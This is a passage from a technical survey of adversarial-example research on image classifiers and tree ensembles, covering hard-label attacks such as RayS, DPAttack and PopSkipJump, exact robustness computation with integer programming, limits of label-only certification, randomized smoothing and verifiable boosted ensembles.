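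| ViT-B/32 | 98.8% | 1,005 | 99.8% | 652 |
| DenseNet-161 | 99.1% | 734 | 99.7% | 458 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.8% | 670 | 99.8% | 343 |

RayS had little room for improvement in success rate, so the gain is almost entirely in queries.

### Sign flipping as an estimate of the gradient's sign

The white-box attack FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and RayS also produces one sign per pixel. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, from January 2026, analyses when the two sets of signs agree.

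One of its theorems implies that an attacker would need to draw about 1.5 × 10¹³ random sign vectors for an even chance that at least one has a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient of a CIFAR-10 network. RayS doesn't draw its directions at random, so the theorem mainly shows that random guessing is impractical.

A second theorem covers the block-by-block search. If ∇L is the gradient of the loss, G is a bound on its largest entry and d̂ is the final direction, then

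sign(∇L) · d̂ ≥ (‖∇L‖₁ / G) · (1 − ϖ)

where ‖∇L‖₁ adds up the absolute entries of the gradient. The term ϖ is the accumulated error from rounds in which the search picked a block other than the one with the most total gradient. The bound is useful only if ϖ is below 1. It has no content for a tree ensemble, where ∇L is zero, although RayS itself still runs there.

The same paper introduces DPAttack, which replaces the all-ones starting direction. It splits the image into small square blocks and breaks each block into coarse and fine patterns, as JPEG compression does. It then adds random noise to each pattern in proportion to how much that pattern varies across the image, converts the result back to pixels and keeps only the signs of the changes. Computing this direction takes no queries, and on a ResNet-50 it gave an average starting distance of 0.078, compared with 0.518 for RayS.

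This start is based on the idea that networks are most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in ordinary images. The evidence is mixed. On a Vision Transformer, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was at least 0.8 for brightness and both colour channels. On the ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 for colour but only 0.03 for brightness, to which the networks are much more sensitive. The start still worked well on the ResNet-50, so this idea may not be the main reason it works.

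DPAttack also changes the blocks. Its starting direction contains runs of neighbouring pixels with the same sign, and the attack flips each run as a whole, whereas RayS's fixed blocks can split them. The table shows success rates on 200 images per test with a limit of 0.05. CLIP is a large model trained on images and text.

| Network | Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
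| ResNet-50 | 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP | 100 | 13.0% | 20.5% | 50.0% |
| CLIP | 1,000 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| CLIP | 6,000 | 82.0% | 88.0% | 92.5% |

DPAttack's better start matters most when queries are scarce, and on the ResNet-50 its advantage disappears by 5,000 queries. The advantage is also much smaller on adversarially trained networks, where DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of ImageNet images with 1,000 queries and RayS on 44.5%. On CIFAR-10 the rates were 21.0% and 20.5%.

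### Thresholds and votes in front of a network

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) repeats a common list of three ways a gradient can become useless. It may be missing or wrong because the model contains a step with no derivative, it may depend on randomness when the model runs, or it may be too small or too large to use. Defensive distillation, covered earlier, makes the gradient too small. Input binarisation adds a step with no derivative, and region-based classification adds randomness. HopSkipJumpAttack's original tests on MNIST digits included both of these defences.

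Input binarisation uses a threshold to turn each pixel into 0 or 1. Small changes to a pixel usually have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Binarisation also gives any network a decision boundary shaped like that of a tree ensemble.

In the random-forest test from the previous section, with the pixel threshold at 0.5, HopSkipJumpAttack needed 25,000 queries to get 99% of the adversarial images within an ℓ2 distance of 3 of the originals. The test left out ℓ∞ because more than 91% of MNIST pixels are below 0.1 or above 0.9, so moving any of them across the threshold takes a change of at least 0.4.

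A search like RayS would get little guidance from a model that binarises its input at 0.5. If every pixel of x₀ is exactly 0 or 1, no change smaller than 0.5 alters the binarised image, so r* in ℓ∞ is at least 0.5. This lower bound comes from knowing the threshold, not from queries. A change just above 0.5 flips every pixel that moves towards the threshold, and a larger change flips no others. Each direction therefore has a boundary distance of 0.5 or none at all, so the distances can't guide the search from one direction to a better one.

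Region-based classification draws random points from a small cube around the input, classifies each with an ordinary network and returns the majority label. Near the boundary, the same input can get different labels on different queries. This made HopSkipJumpAttack's binary search unstable, so the search tolerance had to be loosened to 0.01. With 2,000 queries, the attack found adversarial examples within ℓ∞ distance 0.3 for 82% of images, and within ℓ2 distance 3 for 93%. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as a white-box attack designed for randomised defences.

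An adversarially trained network was much more robust. At the same ℓ∞ distance of 0.3, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 11.0% of images after 50,000 queries.

### Classifiers that answer at random

Binary search is fragile because it never rechecks an answer. Suppose the search runs from x₀ at position 0 to an adversarial image at position 1, and the boundary is at 0.3. The first query, at 0.5, should return an adversarial label. If it wrongly returns the original label, the search discards everything below 0.5. Even if all later answers are correct, the search ends at 0.5. An error in the other direction can leave the search at a point that isn't adversarial.

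HopSkipJumpAttack's binary search takes about 15 queries on an MNIST digit. If 5% of the answers are wrong, at least one error occurs in 54% of searches. Repeating every query and taking a majority vote reduces the errors but wastes queries where the answer is already clear.

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, replaced the binary search with one that expects errors. They assume that the probability of getting the original label at position t on the line follows an S-shaped curve:

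p(t) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(s(t − z))

Here t runs from 0 at the adversarial end to 1 at x₀, and σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The boundary is at z, s sets how sharply the answers change there, and ε is the error rate far from the boundary. The attack starts by treating all values of z, s and ε as equally likely, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each answer. It always queries the point expected to give the most information about the three values. A contradictory answer makes the estimate less certain but doesn't rule out half of the line.

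PopSkipJump then calculates how many random vectors it needs to estimate the direction of the boundary as accurately as HopSkipJumpAttack does without noise. At a sharp boundary, that number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate. The factor is 1.23 at an error rate of 5% and 25 at 40%. PopSkipJump also takes much longer random steps, because a very short step hardly changes the probabilities when the boundary is gradual.

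Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the attacks on 500 MNIST digits, replacing a share of the network's answers with random wrong labels. The table gives each attack's median distance as a multiple of its distance without noise.

| Attack | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | Median queries at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopSkipJump | 1.05 | 1.08 | 17,931 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 3.5 | 6.0 | 13,108 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, best of three answers | 1.3 | 2.2 | 40,813 |
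| Boundary Attack | 34 | 34 | 27,551 |

They also ran PopSkipJump against defences that deliberately add randomness by switching off random units of the network, adding noise to the image, or cropping and resizing it at random. The final distances were close to those HopSkipJumpAttack reached on the same networks without the defence, so the randomness added almost no robustness. At high noise levels, however, an attack could take a million queries, which is an obstacle where a service charges for queries or limits them.

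When a classifier's output is random, a single different label may be an accident, so it no longer puts an upper bound on r*. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead measured the distance to the point where the original and adversarial labels are equally likely, which they could locate only because they had the network's true probabilities. An ordinary random forest doesn't have this problem, because it is random only during training and afterwards always gives the same label for the same input.

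### Checking a claim of robustness

An attacker with white-box access can ignore the weights and only submit queries, so a well-run white-box attack should do at least as well as a label-only one. If the label-only attack does better, something is interfering with the white-box attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists this as a sign of masked gradients, along with one large gradient step working better than many small ones. The paper warns that such signs may not cover every case.

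Hard-label attacks are especially useful for this check because useless gradients and misleading scores cannot affect them. If one finds an adversarial example, any claim that the network resists changes of that size on that input is false.

Gradient masking is the usual reason a gradient attack misses an adversarial example, but not the only one. The Feature Scattering defense looked much weaker when the gradient attack used a different loss. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, HopSkipJumpAttack beat BIM, an iterative version of FGSM, by 11.0% to 7.4%. Stronger white-box attacks had already done about as well as HopSkipJumpAttack on that network, so BIM was probably just a weak attack. It makes sense to try several losses and more steps before concluding that the gradients are masked.

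A defence can also hide its gradients and still be somewhat robust. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests this is the case when accuracy is high under white-box attacks and fair under black-box ones. The three newer defences in the RayS test seem to fit this pattern, since they kept 42% to 47% accuracy, while RayS fooled undefended networks on almost every image. But those percentages are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack could lower them.

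A failed attack does not show that a model is robust. With up to 40,000 queries per image, Sign-OPT reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network only from 87.4% to 85.1%, while PGD reduced it to 50.6%.

A weak hard-label attack can also miss gradient masking that a stronger one reveals. HopSkipJumpAttack left SENSE with 66.6% accuracy, above PGD's 60.1%, so comparing those two attacks would not have suggested masking. On Feature Scattering, HopSkipJumpAttack beat PGD by just four images in 1,000. Its lead was clear only on Adversarial Interpolation, at almost five percentage points.

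For tree ensembles, it is better to compare a hard-label attack with r*, where MILP can compute it, than with a gradient attack. The gradient attack fails on both robust and fragile models, so comparing against it is uninformative.

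## Nine boosted-tree benchmarks where the exact minimal distortion is known

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen et al., 2019) shows how close OPT-attack came to r* on nine boosted ensembles, which Chen and colleagues trained with XGBoost. OPT-attack's own experiments on LightGBM models had not shown this. For each ensemble, the paper reports three average ℓ∞ distances: the upper bound that OPT-attack found from predicted labels, the exact r*, and a certified lower bound. The attack's distance was only 5% above the exact value on one dataset but about 36 times as large on another.

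OPT-attack needed only labels. Computing the other two distances requires access to the trees.

### The closest leaf with a different label

For a single decision tree, r* can be computed from the leaf boxes. For each feature, the gap between x₀ and a box is zero if x₀ lies within the box's interval, and otherwise the distance to the nearer end. The largest gap is the ℓ∞ distance to that leaf, and r* is the smallest such distance among the leaves with a different label.

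In the two-region example from the section on OPT-attack, x₀ is (0, 0) and the label changes in the box (2, 3] × (1, 1.5] and wherever x₁ > 6. The gaps are 2 and 1 for the box and 6 and 0 for the half-plane, so r* is 2. The list of leaves includes the box, which OPT-attack could miss.

Chen and colleagues compute the gaps while traversing the tree, so the running time grows linearly with the number of nodes.

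### Why ensembles are harder

In an ensemble, the label depends on one leaf from each tree, and finding r* involves an NP-complete problem. Kantchelian and colleagues proved this by turning 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a question about trees.

A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Kantchelian and colleagues use one feature per variable, with values above 0.5 meaning true, and build one small tree per clause. With 13 clauses, each tree returns −13 in the one leaf where its clause is false and +1 in every other leaf. The trees' outputs sum to 13 if every clause holds and to at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any clause is false.

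The ensemble therefore has a positive score somewhere only if all the clauses can hold at once. A method that could quickly tell whether any ensemble has a positive score anywhere would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. The norm makes no difference, because the proof is about whether an adversarial example exists at any distance. This is a worst-case result, though, and an ensemble trained on real data can be much easier to check.

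### Writing r* as an integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues compute r* with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which minimises a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. The MILP for the toy ensemble from the first section, with x₀ at (2, 2), is small enough to write out in full.

Three variables record the results of the tests. Each is 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false: p₁ for x₁ ≤ 5, p₂ for x₂ ≤ 6 and p₃ for x₂ ≤ 9. Five more variables record which leaves are active. Tree A has a₁, a₂ and a₃, with values −2, +1 and −2, and tree B has b₁ and b₂, with values −2 and +1. The constraints are:

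- p₂ ≤ p₃, because any x₂ that is at most 6 is also at most 9.
- a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1 and b₁ + b₂ = 1, so that each tree has one active leaf.
- a₁ = p₁, a₂ ≤ p₃, a₃ ≤ 1 − p₃ and b₁ = p₂, so that the active leaves match the tests.
- −2a₁ + a₂ − 2a₃ − 2b₁ + b₂ > 0, so that the label becomes "plus".

The cost is the largest change to either feature. Raising x₁ past 5 takes a change of 3. Raising x₂ past 6 takes 4, and going on past 9 takes another 3. The program therefore minimises r subject to

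3(1 − p₁) ≤ r and 4(1 − p₂) + 3(1 − p₃) ≤ r

The best solution is p₁ = 0, p₂ = 0 and p₃ = 1, which gives r = 4, the value of r* from the first section.

A solver can find the minimum without trying every combination. It fixes some of the variables at 0 or 1, lets the others take fractional values, and finds the minimum of this easier problem. If that minimum is worse than the best complete solution so far, the solver can drop every combination with those fixed values. In the worst case, the running time is still exponential. On the nine benchmarks, the average time per example ranged from 0.012 seconds for a 4-tree model to 68 minutes for a 300-tree model.

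Allowing fractions throughout gives a loose lower bound on r*. In the toy example the minimum falls to about 2.29, because each test can then be partly true. On the benchmarks this bound was between 12% and 31% of r*, and on the largest models it took nearly as long to compute as r*.

### Merging trees level by level

Chen and colleagues find better lower bounds with a method that starts from a fixed radius ε. They discard every leaf whose box lies entirely farther than ε from x₀, then link two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. An input can reach a combination of leaves only if they are all linked to each other, forming a clique.

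The converse also holds, because boxes that all overlap in pairs share a common point, which isn't always true of other shapes, such as discs. On each feature, if every two intervals overlap, the highest lower limit is below the lowest upper limit, so all the intervals share some values. Every clique with one leaf per tree therefore corresponds to real inputs. The set of points within ℓ∞ distance ε of x₀ is also a box, so some of those inputs lie within the radius.

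If the original score is negative, the radius is safe when no clique has a positive sum. Listing every clique takes too long for a large ensemble, so the method first computes a simpler bound by adding up the highest remaining leaf value in each tree, whether or not those leaves overlap. If this sum is negative, no input within ε can change the label.

This first bound can be too pessimistic. Suppose one tree gives +1 if x₁ > 5 and −2 otherwise, and another gives +1 if x₁ ≤ 4 and −2 otherwise. The two best leaves add up to +2, but no input can reach both. Merging the two trees removes that pair and leaves a best sum of −1, which certifies every radius.

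The full method merges small groups of trees, usually two to four at a time. Within each group, it lists the combinations of leaves, one from each tree, whose boxes overlap. It treats each combination as a single leaf with its own box and total value, then adds up the best value from each group. It can then merge the groups in the same way. Each level tightens the bound, and merging all the trees would give the exact answer. Chen and colleagues stopped after a few levels and used a ten-step binary search to find the largest ε they could certify.

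With more than two classes, the method compares the original class with each rival separately and keeps the smallest radius.

### How far the attack was from r*

The table gives the average distances for normally trained models, with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes, covtype describes types of forest cover, and webspam separates spam web pages from legitimate ones.

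| Dataset | Features | Trees | Certified lower bound | Exact r* | OPT-attack | Attack ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 10 | 4 | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 1.05 |
| diabetes | 8 | 20 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 | 1.3 |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 60 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.047 | 1.6 |
| covtype | 54 | 80 | 0.022 | 0.028* | 0.058 | 2.1 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.152 | 2.7 |
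| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 200 | 0.012 | 0.014* | 0.048 | 3.4 |
| HIGGS | 28 | 300 | 0.0022 | 0.0028* | 0.015 | 5.4 |
| MNIST | 784 | 200 | 0.011 | 0.011* | 0.070 | 6.4 |
| webspam | 254 | 100 | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 | 36 |

The exact values with an asterisk are averages over 50 examples, while the attack averages use 500. Each exact value on HIGGS took 68 minutes, so 500 would have taken about 24 days. The four starred ratios are approximate, and would be too high if the 50 examples were unusually fragile. They can't be far too low, because the lower bounds on r* use the larger sample. On MNIST, for example, the average r* over that sample is at least about 0.011, so the ratio is at most about 6.4. The ratios for webspam and breast-cancer, the two extremes, are not affected.

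Chen and colleagues also don't specify which version of OPT-attack they ran. The original minimises ℓ2 distance, and a later one minimises ℓ∞. If they used the original, part of the gap comes from measuring its results in a norm it doesn't minimise.

The ratio follows r* more closely than model size. It is lowest on the model with the largest r* and highest on the one with the smallest, so the attack overestimated the distance most, in relative terms, where the model was most fragile. A likely reason is that the nearest regions with another label are small and easy to miss, as in the two-region example, but Chen and colleagues did not examine where the attack went wrong. Model size doesn't explain the ratios. The ensemble that separates the digits 2 and 6 has the most trees and as many features as any other, but its ratio is only 2.7.

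Errors of this size can reverse a comparison between models. The MNIST model is the third most robust of the nine by the attack's distances, but the third most fragile by the exact distances. The attack changed some pixels by about 18 of the 255 grey levels on average, when a change of about 3 levels would have been enough.

The certified lower bounds were much closer to r*, at 66% to 100% of its value. On the large models, they were also far quicker to compute than r* itself. The HIGGS bound took 1.3 seconds per example, compared with 3.8 seconds for OPT-attack.

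### Did robust training work better than the attack suggested?

Chen and colleagues repeated the measurements on ensembles trained for robustness. An ordinary training algorithm chooses each threshold to best separate the training examples. The robust version, from *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, assumes that an attacker can move each feature by up to a chosen amount. Examples close to a threshold could then end up on either side, so the algorithm picks the threshold that best separates the training examples in the worst case.

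The last two columns show how many times larger each distance was than on the ordinary model. The asterisks again mark averages over 50 examples.

| Dataset | Exact r*, robust model | OPT-attack, robust model | Increase in exact r* | Increase in attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.400 | 0.404 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| diabetes | 0.112 | 0.137 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.036 | 0.054 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
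| covtype | 0.046* | 0.079 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.313 | 0.397 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.091* | 0.153 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| HIGGS | 0.0084* | 0.023 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| MNIST | 0.264* | 0.367 | 24 | 5.2 |
| webspam | 0.015 | 0.048 | 20 | 1.8 |

The attack understated the improvement on every dataset. On MNIST its average distance rose about fivefold, from 0.070 to 0.367, while r* rose about 24-fold, from 0.011 to 0.264. On webspam the attack distance less than doubled, while r* rose 20-fold. The attack had missed the closest adversarial examples on the ordinary models, so its distances could not reflect their removal.

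Robust training reduced accuracy only slightly on most of these datasets. Accuracy stayed at 98.0% on MNIST and fell from 99.2% to 98.3% on webspam. The largest drop was on HIGGS, from 76.0% to 70.9%. The perturbation size used in training is a poor predictor of the resulting r*. The HIGGS model was trained against changes of up to 0.05, but its average r* was only 0.0084.

An attack can also be wrong in the other direction, because a change to the training that makes adversarial examples harder to find without moving them farther away raises the attack distance but not r*. An early hardening experiment by Kantchelian and colleagues may have this problem. They trained a 1,000-tree model to tell 2s from 6s, and in each round they added copies of the training images with up to 28 pixels changed. The MILP solver did not finish on this model within a day, so they reported the best adversarial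 examples it had found within an hour.

By that measure, the hardened model needed changes to more pixels than any other model in the comparison. Those counts are only upper bounds, so they don't prove that it was the most robust. In ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the hardened model's upper bounds were clearly smaller than the original boosted model's distances, which the solver had computed exactly. This proves that r* fell in those norms.

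### Why labels alone cannot certify a radius

OPT-attack's failures on these models might suggest that a better search could eventually certify r* from labels. No search can do so without further assumptions. Suppose an auditor with label-only access wants to certify that a tree ensemble has no adversarial example within some radius ρ of x₀:

1. The auditor makes any finite number of queries within the radius, and every one returns the original label.
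2. The region contains infinitely many points, so it includes at least one point z that the auditor has not queried.
3. Some box around z is small enough to contain none of the queried points.
4. Someone adds one more tree to the ensemble. It returns 0 outside this box and, inside it, a value large enough to outweigh all the other trees. Two tests per feature are enough to define the box.

The new ensemble answers every query as the first did but has an adversarial example within ρ. A rule that certified the first ensemble from these answers would also wrongly certify the new one.

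Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because both ensembles give the same answers and so lead to the same next query. Random queries don't help much either. If the auditor makes n of them and we divide the region into 1,000n cells, at least one cell has at most a 0.1% chance of containing a query. The auditor would almost always miss a box in that cell.

The argument assumes that features can take any value. If each pixel can only take 256 levels, the auditor could in principle query every image within the radius, but letting each of 784 pixels move up or down by one level already gives up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴.

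*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) proves a similar result for an even simpler family of classifiers. Each classifier gives one point in the plane a different label from all other points. Whatever points the auditor queries, the exceptional point could be elsewhere, either inside the radius or far outside it. Certification remains impossible even if the auditor is allowed to confuse a radius of 1 with a slightly larger one.

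The same paper gives cases where labels are enough. If the auditor knows the boundary is a straight line in the plane, the labels of x₀ and the four corners of an ℓ1 diamond settle the question, as in the convex example in the Boundary Attack section. For an ℓ2 circle, no finite number of queries gives an exact answer, but a polygon that fits between the circle and a slightly larger one gives an approximate answer. Ashtiani and colleagues call a set of points a "witness set" if their labels settle the question for every classifier in the family.

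*Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) proves a related lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs to match the best white-box attack. The bound depends on the entropy of the decision boundary, which roughly measures how many different shapes the boundary might have.

### What an auditor would need besides labels

Access to the trees is enough, since the auditor can then run MILP or the clique method. Some services may also reveal r* unintentionally through counterfactual explanations. These reveal much more than an ordinary label because they tell a user what change to the input would have led to a different result, such as a loan approval. If the service always returns the smallest such change, the size of that change is r*, so a single query is enough. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows that repeated queries of this kind can reconstruct a tree ensemble that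 gives the same output as the original on every input.

It would also be enough for the auditor to know that any two thresholds on the same feature, anywhere in the ensemble, are at least w apart. Every region with a constant label then consists of boxes at least w wide on each feature, so a grid of queries with spacing w cannot miss any of these regions. A minimum leaf width in each tree is not enough, because the overlap between wide leaves from different trees can be very narrow. If one tree has a threshold at 5 and another has one at 5.001, the ensemble may change its label only in the thin strip between them.

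The grid is practical only with few features. For ρ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, it has five values per feature, so it requires about 390,000 queries for the 8 features of the diabetes data, 4 × 10¹⁹ for the 28 features of HIGGS, and 10⁵⁴⁸ for an MNIST digit.

### Certifying a smoothed classifier instead

Another option is to replace the classifier with one whose robustness can be certified from labels. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. For each input, g returns the label that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input.

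If f gives the most likely label with probability p_A and the next most likely with probability p_B, no change of ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter g's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With two classes, the formula simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and 99% of noisy copies get the same label, R is about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst case for a shift of length D among all classifiers f that return the top label with probability p_A around x₀. In that case, f has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. The shift lowers the probability of the top label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − D/σ), which stays above one half as long as D is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it applies to tree ensembles as well as neural networks.

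This is consistent with the impossibility argument because the certificate covers g, not f. Hiding a tiny adversarial box near x₀ can reduce f's r* almost to zero, but the noise so rarely lands in the box that p_A barely changes. The owner has to deploy the smoothed classifier to benefit from the guarantee.

The guarantee also holds only with high probability, because p_A must be estimated from a sample of noisy copies. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, give 100,000 copies per input as typical. Even if all of these get the same label, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on p_A is about 0.99993, which limits R to about 3.8σ. Doubling that radius at the same noise level would take roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ copies.

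More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correctly classified within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, using a smoothed network with 67% ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%, from a network with 44% ordinary accuracy.

Horváth and colleagues removed the sampling for ensembles of decision stumps, which are trees with a single test. They group the stumps by feature and add independent noise to each feature, so the features' contributions to the score are also independent. After rounding the leaf values to a grid, they add one feature at a time to compute the exact probability of every possible score. The resulting certificates hold with certainty instead of high probability. Computing them for about 2,000 MNIST images of 2s and 6s, with more than 500 stumps, took around 1.2 seconds in total.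 The method needs access to the stumps, so it is no longer black-box.

### Ensembles trained to be easy to verify

Training can also directly optimise a bound that is easy to compute. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) does this for ℓ∞. For stumps, the worst change to each feature can be found separately, so checking an input takes little more than sorting the thresholds. For deeper trees, the method minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The resulting MNIST model provably classified at least 87.5% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.3 per pixel. Chen and colleagues had certified 78% on their robustly trained MNIST model, and only for changes of up to 0.2.

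Exact verification of other ensembles remains slow. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, ran Kantchelian and colleagues' MILP on random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths from 3 to 9. Running time grew exponentially, or at least as a large power, with both the depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth as many trees made their robustness search 10 to more than 1,000 times faster. The robust training methods that combined good accuracy with short training times usually produced models that were slow to verify.

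*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) avoids this problem by restricting which ensembles the training algorithm can produce. In a "large-spread" ensemble, thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart, where k is the largest change the attacker can make. No value can be within k of two such thresholds, so changing a feature can affect at most one tree, and an attacker can treat the trees separately.

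The 2023 method covers ensembles in which each tree has one vote. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2025) extends it to boosted trees, whose leaf values differ in size. For ℓ∞, the verifier picks the worst reachable leaf in each tree and adds up the values. In an ordinary ensemble, this sum is only the loose first bound of the clique method, because the chosen leaves might not overlap. The leaves always overlap in a large-spread ensemble, so the answer is exact and takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

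Other norms are harder even with this restriction. In ℓ1 or ℓ2, changes to different features draw on the same budget, so the attacker must choose which trees' outputs to change. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one picks the most valuable items that fit within a limited capacity, and Calzavara and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard. Their dynamic-programming solution is fast in practice if the distances can be rounded fairly coarsely.

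To train these ensembles, they modified LightGBM so that it rejects any threshold too close to one in an earlier tree. They compared them with ordinary LightGBM models, which they checked with SILVA, an exact ℓ∞ verifier. The table shows the largest ℓ∞ change they tested on each dataset. The MNIST task was again to tell 2s from 6s, and the Fashion-MNIST task was to tell T-shirts from dresses. "Robust" means the model classifies the example correctly and no permitted change alters its prediction.

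| Dataset | Change allowed | Robust, ordinary model | Robust, large-spread model | SILVA, 500 examples | New verifier, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 47–89% | 88% | 3,448 s | 4 s |
| MNIST | 0.03 | 75–95% | 97% | 3 s | 3 s |
| webspam | 0.0008 | 61–97% | 96% | 2,142 s | 4 s |

The results for the ordinary models are ranges because SILVA timed out after 10 seconds on some examples. The times come from a separate test in which the ordinary and large-spread models were the same size. SILVA was just as fast on MNIST, and Calzavara and colleagues have no clear explanation for that. On Fashion-MNIST models with 125 trees of up to 32 leaves, the new verifier was more than 400 times faster for at least one of the norms they tested.

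The restriction did not reduce accuracy in these ℓ∞ tests. Both kinds of model were 97% accurate on Fashion-MNIST and 99% accurate on the other two datasets. The earlier voting ensembles had lost more accuracy. In a separate comparison on webspam with a permitted change of 0.0006, the voting ensembles were 85% accurate and the boosted ones 97%.

The restriction becomes much stricter as k grows. With features scaled from 0 to 1 and k = 0.03, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.06 apart, so up to 17 trees can test the same pixel. At k = 0.3, which Andriushchenko and Hein used on MNIST, the thresholds would have to be more than 0.6 apart, so at most two trees could test the same pixel.

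## What the leaf-tuple attack gains from knowing the trees

MILP can take minutes or hours to find r* on a large boosted ensemble. Label-only attacks take seconds but can return perturbations much larger than r*. The leaf-tuple attack, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, uses the trees' structure as MILP does but searches greedily. It gives only an upper bound on r*, though usually a much closer one than label-only attacks find. It differs from those attacks in both the information it uses and how it searches, so its advantage could come from either.

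### One leaf from each tree

The attack represents an input by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves that the input reaches, one per tree. All inputs with the same tuple have the same label, and they fill a box, which is the overlap of those leaves' boxes. The attack finds the point in this box nearest to x₀ by moving each feature that is outside the box's range to the nearer end of that range and leaving the other features unchanged.

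In the toy ensemble from the first section, the point (7, 8) reaches the leaf of tree A with box (5, ∞) × (−∞, 9] and the leaf of tree B for x₂ > 6. The shared box is (5, ∞) × (6, 9], and its nearest point to x₀ = (2, 2) is the corner (5, 6). One calculation therefore reduces the ℓ2 distance from 7.81 to r* = 5. From the same start, HopSkipJumpAttack with perfect estimates got no closer than 5.21.

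A real ensemble has many adversarial boxes, so the attack goes on from one tuple to another:

1. List the valid tuples that differ from the current one in a single leaf. The new leaf's box must overlap the box that the other trees' leaves share.
2. Discard the tuples that give the original label. The new score is the old score plus the difference between the two leaf values, so this takes no model query.
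3. Compute the distance from x₀ to the box of each remaining tuple.
4. Move to the closest tuple if it is closer than the current one. Otherwise stop.

With a single tree, the attack can reach any leaf in one change, so it finds r* exactly. In the two-region example from the section on OPT-attack, it moves directly from the half-plane, at distance 6, to the corner of the small box, at distance 2.24.

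### Why most trees can be skipped

Suppose x′ is the point of the current box nearest to x₀. Any closer tuple must contain a point that is closer to x₀ on at least one feature. On that feature, x′ is already at the end of the box's interval, which is a threshold in one of the trees. Crossing the threshold takes the input out of that tree's current leaf, and since only one leaf may change, it must be that one. The attack can therefore ignore every tree whose leaf has no boundary that x′ touches.

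On the HIGGS model, which has 300 trees, an average of 13.5 trees touched the current point, and the attack had 24 tuples to check per step. On MNIST, 125 of the 400 trees touched the point, and there were 368 tuples to check. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking all the tuples takes about as much work as one ordinary query. By contrast, Sign-OPT uses 200 queries to estimate each direction, and HopSkipJumpAttack used between 100 and 632.

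The argument assumes that no two trees share a threshold. Image data often breaks this assumption because pixels have only 256 levels, so the attack lets all trees with the same threshold change together. It also runs from 20 random starting points. When a run stalls, the attack tries up to 300 random changes, each to about a tenth of the features, and continues if one produces a closer adversarial example.

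### Jumping over a region with the original label

Zhang and colleagues use an example with three trees over two features to show how the attack differs from a boundary walk. The walk starts at x′ = (3, 2), the corner of an adversarial box that spans 0 to 3 on the first feature and 0 to 2 on the second. Raising either feature slightly restores the original label. An attack that checks only nearby points stops at x′, although other adversarial regions lie closer to the original input.

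From another point, a, the walk could follow the boundary to a point b that is closer to x₀. The route goes through (5, 10), which is further from x₀ in ℓ1 distance than a is, so an attack that accepts only improvements never takes it.

The leaf-tuple attack gets past both points by changing one leaf at a time. The new leaf has to overlap the box shared by the other two trees' leaves, but it doesn't have to touch the current region. A single change can therefore move the input to the other side of a region with the original label.

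### What local optimality covers

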